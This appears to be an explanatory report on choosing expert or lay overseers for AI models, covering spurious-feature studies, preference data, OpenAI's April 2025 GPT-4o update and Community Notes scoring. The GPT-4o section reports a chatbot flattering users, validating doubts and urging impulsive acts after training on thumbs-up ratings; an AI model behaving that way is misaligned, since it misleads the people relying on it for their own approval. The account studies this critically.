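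The team also deleted the paragraph numbers, which were usually lower in complaints that the court had rejected on formal grounds. The original model had relied on them heavily, and its F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, fell from 81 to 51 when they were removed from the test cases. A model trained without the numbers scored 83, but it may not have relied on legally relevant facts either, because it could still use "represented" and the other spurious words.

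To check the models' reasons, the researchers estimated how much each paragraph had influenced a prediction. If an expert had marked five paragraphs as relevant, they took the model's five most influential paragraphs and counted how many were the same. The corrected model in this table had no paragraph numbers and underwent adversarial training against all three kinds of information:

| Task | Overlap, random choice | Overlap, original model | Overlap, corrected model | F1, original model | F1, corrected model |
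|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Which of the invoked articles did it violate? | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 68.2 | 69.3 |

The original model predicted violations fairly well but chose paragraphs hardly better than chance. The correction raised the overlap on every task with almost no loss in predictive performance, but the corrected model was still only six to nine points above chance. Much of the gain came from deleting the paragraph numbers. The further gain from adversarial training was statistically significant on the test cases for the first three tasks but not for the fourth (p = 0.07), and each comparison used at most 50 cases.

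The team also trained a version that discarded only the identity of the accused state. Its F1 score was 0.3 to 2 points lower, depending on the task, than that of the model that lacked only paragraph numbers. If a lawyer considers that feature improper, the developer could therefore remove it with little loss of performance, at least with these models and cases.

The study's main weakness is its dependence on one expert, who sorted the words, marked the relevant paragraphs for the first task, and later judged 40 pairs of visualisations of what the models had focused on. She rated the corrected model higher, but a model trained to follow her verdicts might well look better to her than to another lawyer. The other three tasks offer a partial check, because their relevant paragraphs came from an earlier dataset and the overlap rose there too. However, that dataset's annotators were told to mark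 facts supporting an allegation, which may not be the facts that establish a violation. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that other experts may divide the words differently, which is likely given how little two human rights lawyers agreed when they marked relevant facts.

### Backgrounds in plant images and photographs

Relying on a single expert is less of a concern when most specialists would share the verdict. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet. They photographed small discs cut from healthy and infected leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. One set of images was in ordinary colour, and the other was hyperspectral, with many more wavelengths of light than a normal camera records.

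The hyperspectral model was right 99% of the time (averaged over the two classes), which seemed too good for such a difficult task. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, showed that it recognised infected samples mainly by the agar under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. Agar under infected leaves reflected light slightly differently. After reviewing the predictions and heatmaps, a plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction.

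The team then retrained the model with a penalty for using the background. In simplified form, the quantity it had to minimise was:

error in the answers + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The sum in the middle runs over all locations in the image. A is 1 at locations the biologist has ruled out and 0 on the leaf. The gradient g measures how much the prediction would change if the model's internal signal at that location changed slightly. A background location with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and one with a gradient of 0.1 adds 0.01, so the sum favors predictions that are insensitive to the agar. Leaf locations add nothing, however much they influence the prediction. The last term is a standard penalty on large values of the model's parameters, θ.

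After retraining, the hyperspectral model relied on the leaf and often on the disease spots. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99% to 95%. The researchers had no images free of the agar problem, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value. When that value was the average of the background, the original model scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. When it was the average of the whole image, the scores were 50% and 82%. The four-point loss on unaltered images was therefore worth accepting if the model was meant for leaves in a field, where there is no agar.

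The correction did not fully work for the colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the model kept using the background under every setting the team tried. Many of the useful differences in the leaf lay outside the range of ordinary colour, so these images gave the model less legitimate information to use. It can be hard to stop a model from using a feature, even one correctly judged illegitimate, when the legitimate features carry too little information.

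It was also easier for the biologist to rule out the background than to say what the model should use. About half of the infected samples had no visible spots, and Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation would look like early in the disease. With the background ruled out, the model could still find signs in the leaf that the biologist didn't know about, but it could also use any spurious feature there.

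Lay overseers can make similar judgments about ordinary photographs. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk to examine what models rely on when they classify images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each of 232 classes, such as a type of bird, the researchers picked the five internal features of a model that contributed most to recognising it. For each feature, workers saw five photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of the relevant area and versions of the photographs altered to exaggerate the feature. They also saw a definition of the class and three typical examples.

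Five workers judged whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose either of the last two, the researchers recorded the feature as spurious. They recorded 160 of the 1,160 features this way. For the class "drake" (a male duck), the spurious features included the water. A standard model recognised 95.4% of the drake images, but its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the researchers added visual noise to the area of any one spurious feature. Noise on a genuine feature, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

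Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and used the workers' verdicts to train models. During training, they added noise outside the areas the workers had accepted and penalised gradients there much as the plant study did. When noise covered everything except the accepted areas, the new model was 12 points more accurate than one trained normally. This gain is partly to be expected, because the model had been trained on the same kind of noise. On clean images it was 0.58 points more accurate, so following lay verdicts did not harm ordinary performance.

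This works for a class such as spiders because almost everyone knows which parts of a photograph are the spider. The workers only had to answer a factual question about what belongs to the animal, because the researchers had already decided that everything else, including the web, was spurious. That rule is open to dispute. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame is good evidence of a matchstick that is too bright to see, so they designed their method to let a model use the surroundings when the object is hidden. The verdict also depends on the class. Workers accepted what seems to be the same mountain feature for volcanoes and valleys but rejected it for skis and marmots.

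With X-rays, lay overseers could catch some errors. Singla and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that recognised hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and a COVID-19 model that relied on text markers. A crowd worker can see that a printed letter is not part of a lung, but without medical training can't tell whether a pale patch inside the chest is an infection, an old scar or normal tissue. The rule about belonging to the object also fails, because a disease often has no clear outline and a radiologist may properly use signs elsewhere in the body. An enlarged heart, for example, can help explain fluid in the lungs.

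Singla and Feizi add that their method may miss signals with no particular location, such as gender and race. If a model inferred a patient's sex from the whole image, there would be no single area for a heatmap to show a crowd worker or a radiologist.

### Internal features of a language model

Information about gender, for example, can be spread over many words in a text, so deleting a few of them may not remove it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead removed features from inside a language model, using a method they called SHIFT. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text, so a person can inspect them and judge whether they are relevant.

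They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by relying on gender alone, and no accuracy figure from that set could show whether it did. The researchers identified 67 internal features that contributed to the classifier's answers. For each one, they read passages that activated it strongly and looked at the words it made the language model more or less likely to produce. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

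| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column shows how often the classifier labeled men as professors and women as nurses, so 50% means that gender no longer helps to predict its answer. The last column shows its accuracy on the worst-handled of the four groups. Although the classifier was retrained on the original one-sided data, it did not return to relying on gender. It performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, which developers often do not have.

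Selecting features by the researchers' judgment worked better than selecting them with gender labels. When the researchers instead used those labels to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy for profession was the same, at 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Their judgment did depend on having features they could interpret. When they tried the same method with the model's individual neurons, they could make sense of almost none of them and gave up.

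The researchers judged the features themselves, without involving nurses or professors. That probably mattered little for this task, since few people would defend using gender to tell the two professions apart. But a feature that responds to words about caring for others might look like a stereotype about women to one judge and a fair description of nursing to another. The language model also had only 70 million parameters, and the autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in its internal activity, so the researchers would have missed anything spurious in that remainder.

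In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) later applied an automated version of SHIFT to the original model and to a larger one, Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. Removing features again made biased classifiers more accurate, and newer types of autoencoder did better than the kind in the first study.

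The AI judge was less convincing. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised Claude's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Even then, agreement between the two sets of ratings (kappa) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and Claude tended to miss features related to either one. Karvonen and colleagues considered this good enough for comparing autoencoders, which was their purpose. Scores with and without the judge's filter were closely correlated (0.81), so its individual mistakes had little effect on that comparison. A developer who wanted to enforce a particular verdict on which reasons a model may use would need a more reliable judge.

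### Features that drive preference data

Researchers can also look for illegitimate reasons in the raters' choices before training a model on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven public preference datasets. They turned each answer into a numerical summary of its meaning, subtracted one summary from the other for each pair of answers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This gave 32 features per dataset, of which about four applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that predicted where the feature appeared in new examples.

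They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for differences in length:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
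| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

On average, these short lists achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. In the Community Alignment data, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

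LMArena is a website where members of the public compare two chatbots' answers, so most of its raters are lay overseers for most subjects. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one chatbot had usually been right to refuse a harmful request, while the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the answer from the chatbot that complied. The researchers decided that a model should not learn this preference, and reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs.

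A reward model trained on the original data picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing 1,000 choices, a small and identifiable set, raised the figure to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the test, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The reversals taught the model to favour refusals in cases like these, which is a stronger intervention than removing a feature to make it indifferent to them.

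The researchers could not tell from the list of features alone which preferences deserved such treatment. LMArena users also disliked answers that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and the researchers counted this among the potentially unsafe preferences, though some users would call it a matter of taste for adults. The sustainability result also needed interpretation. Three quarters of the raters in that dataset placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and after reading the examples, the researchers concluded that raters disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the questions. Reversing those labels would have rewarded irrelevant remarks, but leaving them unchanged risks teaching a model to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

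This method has a serious gap in medicine and law. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries were unlikely to capture whether an answer was right. A list made this way could show that raters prefer bulleted medical advice, but it could not show that they prefer advice with the wrong dose. Three outside machine learning researchers checked the features and found 41 of 47 helpful. A physician reading the same list might have picked out different features as dangerous.

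Reward models can also be made easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one built on features that GPT-4o then labelled. One feature that tended to accompany preferred answers covers ethical considerations, including privacy and respect. To judge whether this feature is legitimate, an overseer would need to read the answers that activate it as well as its label, because an answer can mention ethics at length and still give harmful advice.

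### Features that nobody suspects

Many developers hope that a good explanation of a model's answers will reveal its bad reasons. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models with known faults. For one model, which estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a slight blur in the background. They counted a model as faulty if adding one of these signals to other images switched the prediction to the class it was paired with in training more than 85% of the time.

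They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, tests of how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and the explanations for those images gave no clear sign of the fault. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew what to look for.

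The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds. They warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The median recommendations for the faulty models, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation shown | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
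|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty models. With a warning, only the people who saw the test of named concepts clearly rejected them, and that test requires someone to name the right concept in advance. Adebayo and colleagues add that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject. But expertise may not be enough if the explanation doesn't show the signal.

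*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unsuspected features. The papers may differ partly because they count different things as detection. In the hospital tag experiment, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for a faulty model and a sound one, even on images without the tag, so the heatmaps contained some trace of the fault. But a developer usually has no sound version of the model for comparison, and a strange heatmap does not show that a missing tag is the cause.

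The plant biologist succeeded with heatmaps because the agar was visible in every image and lay outside the leaf. Nobody had to suspect the agar beforehand, since relying on anything other than the leaf was plainly wrong. Schramowski and colleagues also showed that lay people can use explanations when they know the correct rule. They told 106 people that a small pattern of squares counted as positive if its two top corners were white, then showed them a simulated model learning to classify such patterns. People who saw the model highlight the wrong squares lost trust in it even when its answers were right. A lay overseer checking a medical or legal model usually doesn't know the correct rule in advance, as these participants did.

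A more promising approach is to give overseers a list of the features a model might be using, as the decision trees and sparse autoencoders did, so that they can recognise problems they would not have thought of. However, these lists are incomplete. When Santosh and colleagues deleted predictive words for the task of identifying which articles an applicant had invoked, other words about the same topics replaced them in the trees, which remained almost as accurate. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the corrected models still rely on spurious features that the trees did not find, and expect these to be harder to recognise, perhaps even for legal experts.

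## Platforms and chatbots in use

A company can also miss an obvious feature because none of its tests measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. People had liked it in trials, but some of the company's own testers had doubts. Companies that run chatbots and social networks often have to decide whose judgment to follow before anyone knows who is right.

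### OpenAI's update of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to the chatbot, which replied that the idea had potential. Their investigation for The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

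OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's second explanation concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

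Neither account gives the weights of the signals, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but two points lower on user ratings. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points overall. At 40%, it trails by 0.2 points. The flattering answer wins once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even if no one's opinion of either answer changes.

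User ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

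Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks internal experts to talk to the model and then tries it on a small number of users. In this last step, called an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares their ratings and usage. The April update generally did well in the automated tests. Users in the A/B test preferred its replies, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

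Some of the internal experts, however, thought the model felt slightly off. They were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, so they were domain experts in how a chatbot should behave, but not in mental health. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The newspaper's sources describe a clearer warning, which would make it harder to excuse managers for overruling the experts. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

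OpenAI's guidelines already required models to avoid sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the impressions of a few testers. They released the update because users in the trial had liked it, which the company later described as "the wrong call".

Users began to complain immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But that version, from March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an older version because it wanted to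 keep the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Deferring to users after the rollback

The case shows that a developer can follow users' ratings and still build something that many users dislike. A thumbs-up records a reaction to a single reply. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may find out only months later that it was not, and the rating does not capture their change of mind. Most people would probably not stand by their preference for the praise once they knew it was unearned.

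The episode is weaker evidence that experts should overrule users. Most of the people who complained were presumably lay overseers too, so lay feedback both contributed to the mistake and exposed it. They may also have differed from the people in the trial, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. The accounts don't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company that blocked every release that felt slightly off to someone might block many good ones. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

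After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release for problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence and to add tests for sycophancy.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, although a model trained to lower a score may improve more on that score than on sycophancy itself.

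Some users found GPT-5 cold. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it explained that it had restored access to the model after some paying customers said they preferred its warmth. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though it was no longer the default. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

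OpenAI was thus trying to satisfy the demand for warmth without bringing back the flattery. The distinction is reasonable, because people can want a friendly tone without taking it as a judgment of their ideas, whereas unearned praise misleads them. But "Good question" can be either a friendly remark about a good question or empty flattery if it opens every reply. The person who started the forum discussion complained that "Great question!" was already appearing where it had not before.

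OpenAI also has a commercial reason to follow its users' preferences. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe March 2026's GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

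### Clinicians as raters

One lesson OpenAI drew from the episode was that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Designers of chatbots have no special knowledge of psychosis or suicide, so the company turned to clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently helped with mental health conversations by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety or advising on the general approach.

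Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests, which checked replies against its written definitions of good behaviour:

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Replies that met the definitions, previous GPT-5 | Replies that met the definitions, updated GPT-5 |
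|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated results imply that the share of unsatisfactory replies fell by about 89%, 61% and 94%. Clinicians found a smaller improvement in all three areas. The gap does not prove that the automated tests overstated the improvement, because the two methods compared the updated model with different predecessors and probably used different conversations. But it is a reason to keep clinicians involved after a company has turned their advice into written definitions, since clinicians may object to things the definitions omit.

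The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, about the same rate as the physicians in HealthBench. OpenAI acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply.

By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's network has about 260 physicians, so each reviewed roughly 2,700 replies on average if they were the only reviewers. OpenAI turns their comments into criteria that researchers use to measure new models. Physicians also help build its tests. They wrote the conversations for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own work, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

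In another comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated a total of 3,500 answers from these physicians and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and communication, and found that it less often failed to mention warning signs or ask for missing information. Part of this advantage is expected, because OpenAI had developed its models with physicians' criteria for a good answer, which the physicians who wrote answers may not have had in mind.

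An independent test of an earlier product, ChatGPT Health, was less favourable. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave the product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Digital Health Insights reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that physicians agreed were emergencies. In one case, its explanation described signs of early respiratory failure, but it advised the patient to wait. A physician who rated only the explanation would have approved of its reasons, so specialist raters need to check whether the advice follows from it.

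OpenAI does not state in any of its accounts how much weight clinicians' judgments carry in training relative to users' ratings. The numbers of physicians and reviews show that experts take part, but not whose preference prevails when physicians prefer an answer that users like less.

### How Community Notes scores a note

In the social network X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. If a note scores well enough, X attaches it to the post for everyone to see. X publishes its rule for combining these ratings, and specialists have no special role in it. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. In its first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes.

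At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a level that a large group with one political outlook could reach on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. It predicts the rating that a user u will give to a note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful, and i_u reflects how lenient this user is. The last term, f_u · f_n, multiplies a number for the user's viewpoint by a number for the note's. The predicted rating goes up if the two numbers have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score. It represents the note's general helpfulness, meaning the support that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

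The algorithm chooses the values that best reproduce the ratings people have already given, so users who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers. It needs no information about anyone's politics. It also penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large viewpoint numbers, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

For a simplified example, suppose that 80 left-leaning users (f_u = −1) and 20 right-leaning users (f_u = +1) rate two notes. All are equally lenient (i_u = 0), μ is 0.5 and there are no penalties:

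| Note | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Share of all ratings | Viewpoint (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a left-leaning user and 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1 for a right-leaning one, which matches the ratings. A is more popular overall, but its score is lower because its support comes almost entirely from one side. If 95 of the 100 raters had leaned left and the same proportions of each side had approved, 86% of ratings would have been favourable. That would have been enough to pass under the old rule, but A would still have scored 0 under the new one.

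This method prevents the larger political group from deciding the result by supplying more ratings, as happens when developers pool preference data. But it rewards notes that both sides accept, which are not always correct. Note A might be an accurate correction that one side does not want to hear, and Note B might give the wrong dose of a drug. If five of the 30 people who rated B unhelpful were pharmacists who noticed the error, the formula would give their ratings no extra weight. Balancing ratings politically also does not correct for ignorance that both sides share, such as the Chicago students' unfamiliarity with gang signs.

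Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter, tested the method in surveys of its users. People of different political views found notes selected by the algorithm more helpful than notes selected by the old rule. The algorithm's notes also made people less likely to agree with the claims in the posts, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other large studies. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note were less likely to share or like the post. These results show that the notes changed people's minds and behaviour, but not that each note was true, because a persuasive but mistaken note could also make readers doubt a post.

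### Lay crowds compared with fact-checkers

Whether lay people can replace professionals depends partly on the task. Wojcik and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, in which accuracy ratings from small, politically balanced groups of crowd workers predicted whether a majority of professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. This is good evidence that a crowd can reproduce fact-checkers' verdicts on headlines like these at a lower cost. The study cannot show how crowds perform when fact-checkers are wrong, because it used the fact-checkers' majority verdict as the correct answer.

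The evidence is more mixed when raters have to look for information themselves. Wojcik and colleagues cite one study in which well-informed crowd workers did worse than professional fact-checkers, even with help from algorithms, and another in which a large enough panel of informed crowd workers outperformed three expert journalists. In a third, fact-checkers judged websites better than students and historians with doctorates did. The fact-checkers more often left a page to find out what other sources said about it, a habit the historians had not gained from knowing their subject. A developer who needs sources checked should therefore look for people with experience in doing so, which a degree in the subject may not provide.

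The make-up of the crowd also matters. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which crowds selected for greater political knowledge performed better. Community Notes volunteers, unlike the crowds in most experiments, choose which posts and notes to judge. Studies of Birdwatch suggest they tend to pick material from the opposing political side. Results from crowd workers who rated a fixed list of headlines may therefore not apply to these volunteers.

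Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved from professionals to volunteers in 2025. It had paid outside fact-checkers to identify false posts, which it then labelled and showed to fewer people. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship", and Meta ended the programme in the United States and announced a system modelled on Community Notes. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, the company publishes a note only if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that this one is helpful. Contributors must be adults with an account in good standing that is more than six months old, but they need no knowledge of the subject.

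The change from fact-checkers' labels to notes gave users who reject a correction more power to stop it. Before, a fact-checker's verdict could lead to a label even if many users disagreed with it. Now the same correction, written as a note, appears only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. This protects users from a biased fact-checker, but a well-founded correction can fail for lack of agreement without anyone having to show that it is wrong.

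### Delay and organised voting

A note that wins broad support may still appear after most people have seen the post. Volunteers have to notice the post and write a note, and then enough people with different viewpoints have to rate it. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found from X's data that notes appeared too slowly. According to the comment, criticism of this kind led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

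The requirement for agreement also limits how many posts receive a note. During the pilot, a note needed at least five ratings to receive any status, and the average note received about ten. Posts that few volunteers see, or that only one side cares about, are therefore unlikely to get a published note, however misleading they are. There are too few fact-checkers to check everything, but they can choose to check a claim that the public has overlooked.

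A published note can also disappear. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account that wrote the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. Researchers found at least 20 other such calls by that account and one other. These findings do not show that the campaign caused the change, since people outside it may have kept rating the note.

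In this simplified version, the formula is vulnerable to such campaigns because one side can easily block a note, though it can't get one published alone. If 20 more right-leaning users rated note B in the example and all called it unhelpful, its approval on the right would fall from 70% to 35% and its score from 0.2 to 0.025, even if the left's ratings stayed the same. If every left-leaning user called note A helpful, its score would rise only to 0.05.

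### Which decision-makers the public accepts

When platforms choose a system, they might consider whether people accept its decisions as well as whether the decisions are accurate. Martel and colleagues studied acceptance by surveying 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each person judged 20 imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. The panels differed in who sat on them, their size, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed the content. Five questions, such as whether the panel should have the authority to make the decision, measured each panel's legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7.

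The researchers told everyone to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision. People readily accept a decision they like, so a better test of an institution is whether they accept its right to make decisions they dislike. The average ratings were:

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three domain experts | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
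| Three lay people, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three lay people from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

None of the panels in the table held a discussion, and none of the lay members had to pass a test. Lay juries gained legitimacy when they had 30 members, when the members had passed the test, and when they discussed the content. With all three changes, a nationally representative jury scored 4.2 and a politically balanced one 4.15, about the same as the three domain experts. Discussion also raised the experts' rating, to about 4.3. But when people had to choose between two panels, they picked the best lay juries about as often as experts who held a discussion (67% or 68%, compared with 66%).

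Republicans and Democrats differed mainly in their view of experts. Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who held a discussion, and Democrats did the opposite. Yet among the basic panels, even Republicans rated domain experts highest. Martel and colleagues therefore question whether Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers reflected the wishes of its right-leaning users. Republicans also rated lay juries higher when members had to pass the test, so they seem to value knowledge but doubt whether particular groups of experts are impartial.

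An earlier experiment by Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), reported in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed US Facebook users a series of actual posts, each with a randomly chosen decision attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected juries to do well, but participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it.

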